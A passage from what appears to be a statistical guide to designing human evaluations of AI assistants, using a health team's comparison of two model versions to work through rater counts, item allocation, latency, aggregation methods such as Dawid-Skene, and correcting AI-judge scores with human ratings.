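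*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* gave people AI suggestions on 122 items where the model had low confidence. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy did not improve significantly, and people adopted the wrong suggestion 61% of the time.

Explanations can help people catch more of an AI's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI alone answered 60% of them correctly. People who saw its answer with an explanation agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 72.5% (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5), compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. People who saw explanations still accepted more than half of the AI's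 errors, and they gave these explanations the highest trust ratings.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than raters with no help. Showing raters two AI outputs that argued for different verdicts seemed to reduce the problem.

AI critiques could therefore lower the overall error rate and still reverse a comparison. If the critic is built on the same model as B, it may miss B's mistakes while catching A's. The health team should use a critic from a different developer and test it on errors planted in both versions.

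Raters should also record a verdict before they see the critique, then decide whether to change it. If 15 wrong verdicts on gold items become right and 6 right ones become wrong, the critiques have produced a net gain of 9 correct verdicts, and the team can read the 6 new errors to see how the critiques misled raters. This procedure takes longer than showing the critique from the start, so the team loses some of the time saved.

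### Waiting for the model's answer

Raters usually see finished answers, so they don't experience the wait. A model version that thinks for 40 seconds and then gives a thorough answer will do better in such an evaluation than with a worried parent who is waiting for the reply. This gap has probably grown as more models reason at length before they reply.

The easiest solution is to report the wait next to the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does this for OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% with a simulated delay of roughly 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% with roughly 75 minutes. Astra was both better and faster, so readers don't have to trade quality for speed. If the better model were slower, they would need both numbers to choose between the two.

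For a health assistant, the team should record how long the first words and the complete answer take to appear. It should report the slowest 5% of cases as well as the median, because an average can hide a few very long waits. It also helps to count the time people spend after the answer arrives. In GDPval, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional when only the model's own time was counted, but only 1.12 times as fast after including the time to review its work and redo the tasks where the professional's work was better.

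To learn how much people mind the wait, the team can replay it. Raters send a question and the answer appears at the speed at which the model originally produced it. The team should assign delays at random and separately from the answers, so that it can tell the effect of the wait from the effect of the text. The average satisfaction scores, out of 5, might look like this:

| | After 5 seconds | After 40 seconds |
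| --- | --- | --- |
| A's answers | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| B's answers | 4.2 | 3.7 |

If A really takes 5 seconds and B takes 40, people would rate A higher, 3.9 to 3.7. B's text is better by 0.3 points at either speed, so the team should try to make B faster before giving up on it.

Each rater should see one answer at a time in this test. If both answers loaded side by side at their real speeds, raters would start with the faster one and could soon learn to recognise each version by its delay. The waiting also costs money, because 600 answers with a 40-second delay add nearly 7 paid hours.

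Paid raters may mind waiting less than users do. The most realistic measurement is therefore an A/B test, run after the accuracy checks, in which the team counts how many users leave before the answer arrives. These users never rate the answer, so the team has to count them separately from the satisfaction scores.

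## How many raters, how many items and who rates what

Suppose the health team uses all 1,000 ratings for side-by-side comparisons. It could collect one rating on each of 1,000 questions, or ratings from five different people on each of 200. Either way, it could split the work among 10 raters or 50. All four plans use the same number of ratings, but the worst has a standard error almost twice that of the best.

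### The error in B's estimated lead

Score each comparison +1 if the rater picks B and −1 if the rater picks A. The average score estimates B's lead. An average of 0 is a tie, and an average of 0.10 means B wins 55% of the time. Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = B's true lead + question effect + rater effect + remainder

The question effect is how much larger B's advantage is on this question than on the average question. For example, B may be better on drug interactions and worse on diet. The rater effect is how much more this rater favours B than the average rater does, perhaps because the rater likes long answers. The remainder is everything else, including a rater's reaction to a particular answer and lapses of attention.

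The team averages N × K scores. Each of the N questions appears K times, so the question effects average out over N questions. If R raters share the work equally, the rater effects average out over R people. The remainder is new in every rating, so it averages out over all N × K ratings. Assuming the three are independent, their variances add up:

variance of B's lead = item variance / N + rater variance / R + remaining variance / (N × K)

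The standard error is the square root of this. Each term has to be reduced in a different way. If the 200 questions happen to suit B, asking more people about them won't help. Nor will adding questions help if the ten raters happen to like long answers.

Suppose the three variances are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. They add up to 1, as they should, because scores of +1 and −1 have a variance of about 1 when the contest is close. The rater variance looks small, but its square root is 0.22, so a typical rater's own win rate for B is about 11 percentage points above or below the average. With 10 raters and one rating per question, the variance is:

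0.30/1,000 + 0.05/10 + 0.65/1,000 = 0.0003 + 0.005 + 0.00065 = 0.00595

The standard error is therefore 0.077. The same calculation gives the other plans:

| Raters | 1,000 questions, one rating each | 200 questions, five ratings each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.049 |

Halving these figures gives the standard error of B's win rate, so 0.077 corresponds to about 3.9 percentage points. With one rating per question, going from 10 raters to 50 cuts the error by 43%. Collecting five ratings per question instead of one increases the error in every row, because the team covers fewer questions and the other two terms stay the same.

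With 10 raters, the rater term makes up 84% of the variance, so collecting more ratings from the same people hardly helps. If they judged 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, the standard error would fall only from 0.077 to 0.071. Fifty raters would give a much smaller standard error with a tenth as many ratings.

The rater term belongs in the formula if the team wants to know what people like its raters would prefer. If it only wanted to know what these ten people prefer, it could drop the term, and the standard error would be 0.031. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, likewise treats raters as a random sample when the conclusion is about raters in general, and as fixed when it is about one specific set. The health team wants to predict what its users would choose, so it should keep the term.

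### The cost of adding raters

Every new rater needs some practice, which uses up ratings. Suppose each rater spends 10 of the team's 1,000 ratings on practice, and each question gets one rating. The variance is then:

0.95 / (1,000 − 10R) + 0.05 / R

The standard error is lowest, at 0.053, with about 40 raters. If each rater goes through the 40-answer calibration round described earlier, the best number of raters is about 15, and the standard error rises to 0.076. A long calibration round is therefore not worthwhile when the team only wants to know what people prefer, and is better kept for the accuracy rubric.

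Psychologists face the same choice when they divide a fixed number of trials among participants. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, simulated reaction-time experiments using eight large datasets. For most of the 19 effects studied, many participants with few trials each gave a better chance of detecting the effect than few participants with many trials, but the best split depended on how the effect changed with practice. Raters also change with practice, as Karpinska and colleagues' English teachers did, so the health team should avoid the extreme of 1,000 raters with one comparison each.

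*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many raters and items are needed to rank several systems. More than 1,900 people in India compared seven text-to-speech systems in ten languages, making over 120,000 comparisons in total. A sample of 100 to 200 raters was enough to reproduce the ranking from the full data with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. With 200 raters, this took about 1,000 sentences, or 500 if there were only three systems. But the systems differed widely, with overall win rates from 19% to 70%, so comparing two similar versions of an assistant could easily require more data.

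### One rating per item: the evidence from translation

The best test of these choices on real ratings comes from a machine translation study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024). Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents. There were 15 systems and 7 raters for English to German, and 13 systems and 6 raters for English to Chinese, counting a human translator as one system in each language. Three raters judged every system's version of each document, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings of individual segments, most of them one sentence long. A formula turned the type and severity of the errors into a score.

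The researchers had three sets of ratings for every document, so they could simulate smaller evaluations by drawing subsets of the data. They simulated each design repeatedly, usually 250 times, and measured how often two evaluations with the same design agreed.

Their measure, the stable ranking probability, is the share of pairs of evaluations in which every statistically significant difference between systems in the first evaluation points the same way in the second. The difference need not be significant in the second. Suppose the first evaluation finds system A significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. If the second puts A ahead of B but D ahead of C, the pair of evaluations counts as a failure.

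The researchers chose such a strict measure because milder ones barely distinguished good designs from bad ones. Many of the systems were so far apart that almost any design ranked them correctly. However, an evaluation too small to find any significant difference still scores perfectly on the strict measure, because it has no findings for a repeat to contradict. A team that uses the measure should therefore also report how many differences its design detects. Stability is a form of reliability, so a stable ranking can still be wrong.

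To find the best number of ratings per item, Riley and colleagues compared rating a set of documents once each with rating half as many documents twice each. Single ratings consistently gave more stable results in both languages. The researchers recommend single ratings when the budget is fixed, but warn that the best balance could differ for other tasks or less experienced raters.

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) supports this advice with a proof that a model's average score is most precise when every rating covers a different item. Two ratings of the same item share its difficulty, so the second adds less information. The proof ignores differences between raters, but its conclusion also holds in the formula above, because the rater term does not depend on K.

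Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar theorem about finding the more accurate of two yes/no classifiers when the human labels contain errors. They show that collecting one label each on more items works better than the usual practice of collecting several labels per item and taking a majority vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) describes this result as applying to large enough budgets under particular assumptions, so it may not apply to every small evaluation.

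The advice changes if items are expensive. Suppose a clinician has to write reference guidance for each question, which costs as much as c ratings. Leaving the rater term aside, the best number of ratings per question is then:

K = √(c × remaining variance / item variance)

If the guidance costs as much as 10 ratings, K is √(10 × 0.65 / 0.30), or about 5. Collecting more ratings per item also makes sense when items are scarce. If only 200 suitable questions exist, the team can still reduce its error by having each one rated again.

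### Giving both answers to the same rater

The team also has to decide which rater gets which item. In side-by-side comparisons, part of this is already decided because one person sees both answers. With the accuracy rubric, however, A's answer to a question could go to a strict clinician and B's to a lenient one.

Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning translations:

- The same rater judges every system's translation of a document.
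- Each rater judges equally many translations from each system, but of different documents.
- The assignment is random, so a rater may see more of one system than another.

The first was much more stable than the third, and roughly twice as stable for English to German. The second usually fell between them. Balancing the systems cancels only a rater's general strictness. Using the same documents as well cancels strictness about particular content, such as a clinician's unusually high standards for answers about pregnancy.

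Using the same questions for both versions also removes differences in difficulty. Zouhar and colleagues prove that the more items two models share, the more precise the estimated difference between them. Suppose question difficulty contributes 0.20 to the variance of accuracy scores, everything else contributes 0.30, and each version gets 200 ratings. If the versions answer different questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.50 / 200) = 0.071. If they answer the same questions, difficulty cancels and the standard error is √(2 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.055. With different questions, the team would need 333 ratings per version to get the same precision.

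For the 600 comparisons and 400 accuracy ratings suggested earlier, the team could use this plan:

- Comparisons: 50 lay raters judge 12 questions each, and no two raters get the same question. By the formula, B's win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.
- Accuracy: 10 clinicians each score both answers to 20 questions, one answer at a time and in random order. This makes 40 ratings per clinician and 200 for each version.

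The team should assign questions to raters at random in both parts. If one rater got all the questions about children, the team could not tell whether those ratings reflected the rater's taste or the nature of the questions.

### Workload limits

On many crowdsourcing platforms, raters can do as many items as they like, so the fastest do the most. The formula's rater term then becomes the rater variance multiplied by the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the work. With ten equal shares, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one rater does half the work and the other nine split the rest equally, the sum is 0.5² + 9 × 0.056² = 0.28, the same as for 3.6 raters with equal shares. In the example with one rating per question, this raises the standard error from 0.077 to 0.122. The fastest raters may also read the least, so capping each person's ratings protects validity as well as precision.

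Riley and colleagues recommend giving each rater an equal share of the documents, but their evidence conflicts. Equal shares produced more stable rankings for English to German, while very unequal shares did so for English to Chinese. They note that the Chinese raters agreed unusually well about the overall ranking (an average rank correlation of 0.85 between two raters, against 0.69 for German) but agreed less than the German raters about single documents (0.29 against 0.40). Two Chinese raters who each judged many documents would therefore reach much the same ranking, whereas raters who each judged a few would differ more.

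The simulation may also have favoured unequal shares in Chinese. The Chinese documents came in two sets, each with its own three raters. If a single rater covers each set, only nine evaluations are possible, so two evaluations picked at random have a one in nine chance of being identical. A real repeat with new raters would not have this built-in chance of agreement. The health team should give its raters equal shares, since it cannot know beforehand that any of them would reach the same verdict alone.

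### Adjusting scores for strict and lenient raters

A team can also correct for strictness after collecting the ratings. Riley and colleagues found z-scores the most useful method for this. A z-score is the rater's score minus that rater's average, divided by that rater's standard deviation. Suppose a lenient clinician averages 1.6 out of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a strict one averages 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7. A score of 1 from the lenient clinician becomes (1 − 1.6) / 0.5 = −1.2, well below that clinician's usual score. The same score from the strict clinician becomes −0.14, about average for that clinician.

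Z-scores made rankings more stable, but often only slightly when the evaluation already followed the other advice. They helped most when raters had unequal workloads or judged different mixes of systems. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend them only weakly. Two other methods, giving all raters the same average score and adjusting for the number of errors each rater found, helped less consistently.

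Z-scores can hide a real difference between the versions in two situations. If one clinician scores only A's answers and another only B's, both will have an average z-score of 0, whichever version is better. The shared calibration set that Licht and colleagues used is a better remedy in that case. The team should also never subtract each rater's average from side-by-side choices scored +1 and −1, because that average is the rater's estimate of B's lead, and subtracting it would turn every result into a tie.

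### Simulations that favour ten or more ratings per item

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to recommend the opposite of single ratings. It simulated the comparison of two models using five sets of human labels, including labels for toxic comments, offensive posts and unsafe chatbot conversations (the DICES data). It found that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough to tell two models apart, and that the smallest total that worked almost always involved more than 10 ratings per item.

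In the simulation, each item has its own distribution of human opinion, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". Model A draws its responses from exactly that distribution. Model B draws from a mixture of the same distribution and random noise. The researchers then measured how closely each model matched a fresh set of simulated human ratings, and looked for the smallest budget that would show A to be better at the usual 5% significance level. With 30% noise in model B, they found:

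| Human labels | Comparing majority votes: total ratings (per item) | Comparing the whole spread: total ratings (per item) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Unsafe chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

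The first column of results uses accuracy, the share of items on which the model's most common response matches the most common human one. One or two ratings per item were best for four of the five datasets. The second uses total variation, which adds up the differences between the model's share of each response and the human share. This metric needed far more ratings per item, because one rating cannot show whether people are split 60–40 or 90–10. Even five ratings estimate a 60% share with a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 ratings.

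The low totals in the last column imply very few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings, at 140 per item, covers only seven posts, and the bottom row covers a single tweet. This works in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item, so almost any item will show the noise. In the formula, this makes the item variance of the difference small, which leaves little reason to collect more items. But a new version of a health assistant is likely to improve some answers and worsen others, and an evaluator could learn little about the rest from seven questions.

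The best number of ratings per item (K) also depends on the statistic the team reports. For total variation, 40 to 240 ratings per item gave the lowest p-values, but one to eight gave the narrowest confidence intervals at the same budgets. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings because, they say, doing so would cost more than their laboratory can afford.

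Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted a similar simulation for numerical scores to seven datasets. They conclude that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, the average gap between a model's scores and the human scores reached significance only with at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all. They suggest that increasing the number of raters to 100 per item could make an evaluation more sensitive.

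They found the reverse when they counted "wins", the share of items on which one model came closer to the human average than the other. Adding items then helped more than adding ratings per item. If model A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, extra ratings might change A's error to 0.11, but A still wins. Extra ratings on an item therefore often leave the winner unchanged, while each new item adds another win or loss.

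### Whether the recommendations conflict

Riley and colleagues study which system produces better output on average. In their simulations, Homan and Pandita and their colleagues instead compare models on how well they reproduce human ratings. Those models do the rating, like an AI judge or a filter for toxic comments, whereas in a translation evaluation or the health team's comparison, people rate what the models wrote.

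The number of ratings each answer needs depends on what the team wants to learn. Suppose 60% of users find a health answer reassuring, and one AI judge predicts 60% while another predicts 90%. Both get the majority verdict right, so testing them on majority verdicts can't show which is better. The team needs dozens of ratings of that answer to see that the first judge is more accurate. But if the team only wants to know whether users find B's answers more reassuring than A's overall, it doesn't need a precise figure for any single answer, because errors on individual questions average out.

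Korn and Welty (2026), who were also behind the simulations, make a similar distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They explain that more items are generally better for matching the majority vote, while more raters per item are generally better for capturing the range of opinion. They also say that one, three or five raters per item are often insufficient. That warning is sound for measuring the range of opinion, but teams should not apply it to average preferences.

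Homan and colleagues also describe how to adapt their method to generated text by dropping the human reference ratings and simulating the ratings each model's outputs receive. They don't report results for this version. Until someone does, Riley and colleagues' experiment is closer to the health team's task, although it involves translators rather than patients or clinicians.

The right design therefore depends on the question:

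| What the team wants to know | Design |
| --- | --- |
| Which version do people prefer overall? | One rating per question, with as many questions and raters as the budget allows |
| Which version is more accurate on average? | One clinician per question, who scores both answers |
| How divided are users about a sensitive answer? | A few chosen answers with about 50 raters each, which gives a standard error of at most 7 points for each answer |
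| Which AI judge better predicts the majority verdict? | Many items, usually with one or two ratings each |
| Which AI judge better predicts the spread of opinion? | At least 10 ratings per item and often far more, on enough items to cover the task |

With single ratings, the team cannot calculate agreement between raters. It can solve this by having two people judge some of the questions. If 50 raters judge 800 questions once and another 100 twice, the standard error of B's lead rises only from 0.044 to 0.045.

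### Counting raters as well as ratings

Homan and colleagues and the first study by Pandita and colleagues treated all ratings as independent, as if a different person had given each one. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), measured what this assumption leaves out. In the DICES data, the same people rated every conversation, so the researchers could track each person's ratings across items.

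They created simulated datasets by drawing conversations and raters at random from the real data. In one version, they drew new raters for each conversation, which breaks the link between ratings by the same person. In the other, they kept each rater's ratings together. With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, keeping them together raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

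The effect was larger in other tests. The raters of toxic comments had worked in batches of 20 comments. When the simulation reproduced these batches, the budget needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings. When model B had 20% noise instead of 30%, which made the difference between the models smaller, accuracy on the DICES data never reached significance with whole raters, even with 50,000 ratings.

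The health team could easily make this mistake. Suppose 10 raters judge 100 questions each and B wins 54% of the 1,000 comparisons. If the team treats the comparisons as independent votes, B leads by 2.5 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.01. With the rater term included, the lead is about one standard error, and the p-value is roughly 0.3.

If each question has only one rating, the team can avoid the mistake by calculating B's average score for each rater, then using the standard deviation of those ten averages, divided by √10, as the standard error. This includes all three terms of the formula. If several raters share questions, the team can repeatedly draw questions and whole raters at random, as Pandita and colleagues did, and see how much the result varies.

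### Using a pilot to estimate the variances

The variances of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 were made up for illustration. To estimate its own, the health team needs a small pilot in which every rater judges every question, because otherwise it cannot tell an unusual rater from an unusual set of questions. For example, 10 raters could judge the same 20 questions, for a total of 200 ratings. The team then calculates three figures:

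1. Remaining variance. From each score, subtract that question's average and that rater's average, then add the overall average. Square the results, add them up and divide by 19 × 9 = 171. Suppose this gives 0.65.
2. Item variance. Take the variance of the 20 question averages, say 0.365. Each is an average of 10 ratings, so 0.65/10 = 0.065 of this is left over from the remainder. The item variance is 0.365 − 0.065 = 0.30.
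3. Rater variance. Take the variance of the 10 rater averages, say 0.0825. Each covers 20 questions, so subtract 0.65/20 = 0.0325. The rater variance is 0.05.

The team can put these figures into the formula to compare any plans. Researchers in education call the pilot a G-study and the projection a D-study. Radiologists plan studies of diagnostic tests in a similar way. In one example, *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* uses pilot data on 114 cases to plan a study with five readers and 213 cases.

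*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the method to automated tests of language models. In a pilot with 30 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The projection therefore favoured adding the other 170 available questions first and then trying more wordings of the prompt, which roughly halved the error. Adding only questions stopped helping once all of them had been used, just as the health team would eventually gain little from new questions if it kept the same ten raters.

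The projection has to match the claim the team wants to make. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* separates errors that change the order of the things being rated from errors that move all scores up or down. If the same clinicians score A and B, their general leniency cancels out of the difference, so the projection can leave it out. But if the team wants to report that B averages 1.7 out of 2 for accuracy, the projection has to include leniency as a source of error, because it shifts that average.

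A pilot with just ten raters gives only a rough estimate of the rater variance. In the example, the estimate of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the team should check whether its plan would still work if the true variance were 0.10. The study's standard error would rise from 0.044 to 0.054 with 50 raters and one rating per question, and from 0.077 to 0.105 with 10 raters. Hiring more raters is therefore also safer when the team doesn't know how much they differ.

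The pilot would use a fifth of the health team's budget, which is a lot for a single decision. If the team has old ratings in which several people judged the same questions, it can estimate the variances from those instead. If it runs the pilot, it can count those ratings towards the final result, provided that it doesn't change the rubric afterwards and chooses the number of raters and questions without looking at which version is ahead.

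## Combining ratings and adding automatic scores

If each question gets one rating, the health team only has to average the scores to get B's win rate. It needs a rule for combining ratings when several people judge the same item and it wants one verdict, for example to write gold items, check an AI judge, or decide whether an answer is dangerous.

Suppose three clinicians give an answer 2, 2 and 0 for accuracy. The team has four options:

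| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 |
| Adjudication | The score a senior clinician gives after reading the answer and the three clinicians' reasons |
| Keeping the whole spread | Two 2s and a 0 |

The 0 may mean that one clinician noticed a dangerous interaction that the others missed. A majority vote discards this warning, and averaging produces a score that suggests a minor flaw, which none of the three reported. Adjudication is therefore the best choice for accuracy. Satisfaction has no right answer to adjudicate, and a vote can erase a minority's views, so the team should keep the individual satisfaction ratings.

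Majority voting also exaggerates a lead. If 60% of people prefer B on each question, B wins 60% of single ratings but wins the majority vote of five raters on 68% of questions. A team that reports the 68% figure should say that it comes from majority votes, because readers will probably take it as the share of people who prefer B.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove that the best way to combine ratings depends on how the team measures error. An AI judge that always gave the majority verdict would match the other raters at least as often as any single rater does. If the team instead uses root mean square error on a numerical scale, the best judge would give the average rating. Both results concern how closely a judge matches the raters, who may be wrong.

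### What voting and adjudication gain

If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78%

With five raters, the figure is 84%, and it keeps rising towards 100% as the team adds more.

Shared mistakes remove most of this gain. Suppose that every rater makes the same mistake on a quarter of the answers, perhaps because none of them knows about a certain interaction. If each rater is right 93.3% of the time on the rest, each is still right 70% of the time overall. Three votes now reach 74% and five reach about 75%, which is the limit for any number of votes.

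The team can get the same verdicts as a majority vote of three with fewer ratings by asking the third rater only when the first two disagree. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of yes/no items, so this takes an average of 2.42 ratings per item instead of 3. If the third rater is a senior clinician who is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.90 = 87%.

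The senior clinician would do slightly better by rating everything alone, so adjudication makes sense only when that person's time is scarce or expensive. Adjudication also misses the 9% of items on which both raters are wrong, because they agree and the adjudicator never sees those items. The team should therefore mix a random sample of items the raters agreed on into the adjudicator's work. The adjudicator should score each answer before seeing the earlier scores and without knowing which version produced it.

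### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much say as a careful one. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how accurate each rater is, without gold items, and weights the votes accordingly. For yes/no ratings of whether an answer is dangerous, it works like this:

1. Give every answer a provisional verdict by majority vote.
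2. Compare each rater with the provisional verdicts. Estimate how often the rater flags dangerous answers, and how often the rater flags safe ones by mistake.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is dangerous.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the majority verdicts, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 can overturn a vote. Suppose 20% of answers are dangerous. Rater 1 flags 90% of the dangerous answers and 5% of the safe ones, while raters 2 and 3 each flag 40% of the dangerous and 10% of the safe. Only rater 1 flags a particular answer. The method compares two products:

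dangerous: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.065

safe: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.032

The answer is therefore dangerous with probability 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.032) = 67%, even though two of the three raters passed it. Raters 2 and 3 miss most dangerous answers, so a pass from them is weak evidence that an answer is safe.

The weights are simpler if both verdicts are equally common and each rater makes both kinds of error equally often. A rater who is right with probability p then gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker raters have a combined weight of 2.03, so the better rater outweighs them even if all five disagree, but in that case has only a 54% chance of being right.

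The method fails when most raters share an error. Suppose a pharmacist and four lay raters judge 100 answers. Twenty contain a wrong dose, which all five people catch, and another 20 contain a drug interaction, which only the pharmacist catches. The majority passes 80 answers, including the 20 with interactions, so in step 2 the pharmacist appears to have raised 20 false alarms, while the lay raters appear perfect. Repeating the steps increases the estimated probability that the wrong verdicts are correct. Raters who copy from the same chatbot cause a similar problem, because the method counts their shared verdict as several independent pieces of evidence.

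Gold items help here because, if the team fixes the verdicts on some interaction answers from the start, the method's accuracy estimates can reflect that the pharmacist is right about them. The method also needs plenty of overlapping ratings. A rater who judges 20 answers may see only four dangerous ones, so a single miss changes the estimated detection rate by 25 percentage points. With only one rating per question, the method can't work. The team should never use it on preferences, where it would treat unusual taste as inaccuracy.

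### Correcting an AI judge with human ratings

An AI judge can score thousands of answers for the price of a few human ratings, but its scores may be biased. The team can measure the bias on a random sample of items that people also rate, then subtract it:

corrected estimate = judge's result on all items + (human result − judge's result on the shared items)

Suppose the judge picks B on 62% of 5,000 questions. On a random 300 of these, people pick B on 55% and the judge picks it on 60%. The judge's rate is 5 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 62 + (55 − 60) = 57%.

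Whether this beats the plain human figure of 55% depends on how often the judge and the human disagree about single questions:

| Share of the 300 questions on which they disagree | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 15% | 2.2 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points |
| 35% | 3.4 points |

The estimate for the 5,000 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points when it uses only the 300 human ratings. If the automatic scores disagree with human ratings 15% of the time, the correction improves the estimate about as much as 200 extra human ratings would. At 25% disagreement it doesn't help, and at 35% it makes the estimate worse. High disagreement is realistic, since OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts only 65.7% of the time.

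If the judge is weak, the team can apply only part of the correction. The formula becomes 55 + b × (62 − 60), where b is between 0 and 1. Setting b to 1 gives 57%, 0.5 gives 56%, and 0 gives 55%, which ignores the judge. The team can estimate the best b from the shared items, but the estimate is noisy when there are few human ratings. The 300 questions also have to be a random sample. If the team picks the ones that look hardest, it will measure the judge's bias on hard questions and wrongly subtract it from all of them.

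### Using automatic scores to choose what people rate

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested several procedures for teams that haven't yet collected their human ratings. They took items that people had already rated, hid the ratings, and let each procedure reveal a limited number, usually a quarter. They could then compare its estimate with the result from the full set. Three datasets held preferences between model responses. A fourth held people's judgments of whether the cited evidence supported each answer from 19 question-answering systems.

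The simplest procedure, which was hard to improve on, is to sort the items by automatic score, divide them into ten groups, and have people rate the same share of each group. The estimate is the average human rating, with each group weighted by its size. The automatic scores are used only to form the groups, so bias in them makes the grouping less useful but doesn't bias the estimate.

Without the groups, mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and more than twice as high for at least ten of the 19 question-answering systems. By the standard formula for sampling from a fixed pool, a team that didn't use the groups would need roughly 5% to 40% more human ratings to get the error as low on the preference data, and about twice as many for some of the question-answering systems.

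Once the items were grouped, correcting the estimate hardly helped. Even the best possible linear correction, which a real team couldn't know in advance, cut the remaining error by only 1% to 5%. Without groups, a fitted correction cut the error by 5% to 38% on the preference data. Grouping and correction mostly use the same information, so the health team needs only one of them. If it has 5,000 questions and can collect 300 ratings, it could make ten groups of 500 questions and collect 30 ratings in each.

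Liu and colleagues also tried giving more ratings to the groups where the automatic scores implied more uncertainty. This reduced error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change in error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores implied near certainty that the evidence supported the answers in the top group, so the rule cut that group from 25 ratings to 5. However, people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported.

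More precise scores for most systems did not always lead to a better choice between them. With 100 ratings per system, the uneven plan picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for equal shares. Some adaptive plans, which used early ratings to decide where to collect more, also gave misleading intervals. In one set of tests, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

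Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with equal shares and five to ten groups, or fewer if the budget is small. With 100 ratings on a dataset that already had four task categories, ten groups per category left 30 of the 40 groups with only two ratings each, and five worked better.

### Spending more ratings on the leading systems

When a team compares many systems, it can collect fewer ratings for the clearly poor ones. Zouhar and colleagues tested a method in which people first rate every system on five items. A program then picks each next system to rate at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With 15 systems, the leader gets about 30% of the later ratings and the last one about 2%, compared with 6.7% each if the ratings were split equally.

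They simulated this on 37 translation evaluations from 2023 to 2025, with an average of 15 systems and 570 items. They measured how well each ranking matched the one from all the ratings, giving much more weight to the top places. With the same number of ratings, the average correlation rose from 0.924 with equal shares to 0.951, as high as for a procedure that could look up the true ranking. The overall ranking got slightly worse, with the unweighted correlation falling from 0.892 to 0.885. They didn't convert these results into a percentage of ratings saved.

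Item order also matters. If easy items come first, systems with few ratings look better than they are. In that case, the correlation for the rank-based plan fell to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal shares. A statistical adjustment for item difficulty fixed most of this. Raters who see more and more good outputs may also become stricter, which a simulation on old ratings cannot show. The 2026 edition of the WMT translation competition used adaptive allocation live.

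The health team has nothing to reallocate, because every side-by-side comparison includes both of its versions.

### When an AI judge can replace a rater

Correction still needs new human ratings for each evaluation. Some teams would rather check an AI judge once and then rely on it. The usual check is how often the judge matches the majority of human raters, but a figure such as 70% means little by itself, because individual raters don't always match it either.

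The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues compares an LLM judge with each human rater. At least three people rate the same set of at least 50 to 100 items. The team then leaves out one rater at a time and counts how often the judge agrees with the remaining raters better than the left-out rater does, and how often the left-out rater does better, with ties counted for both.

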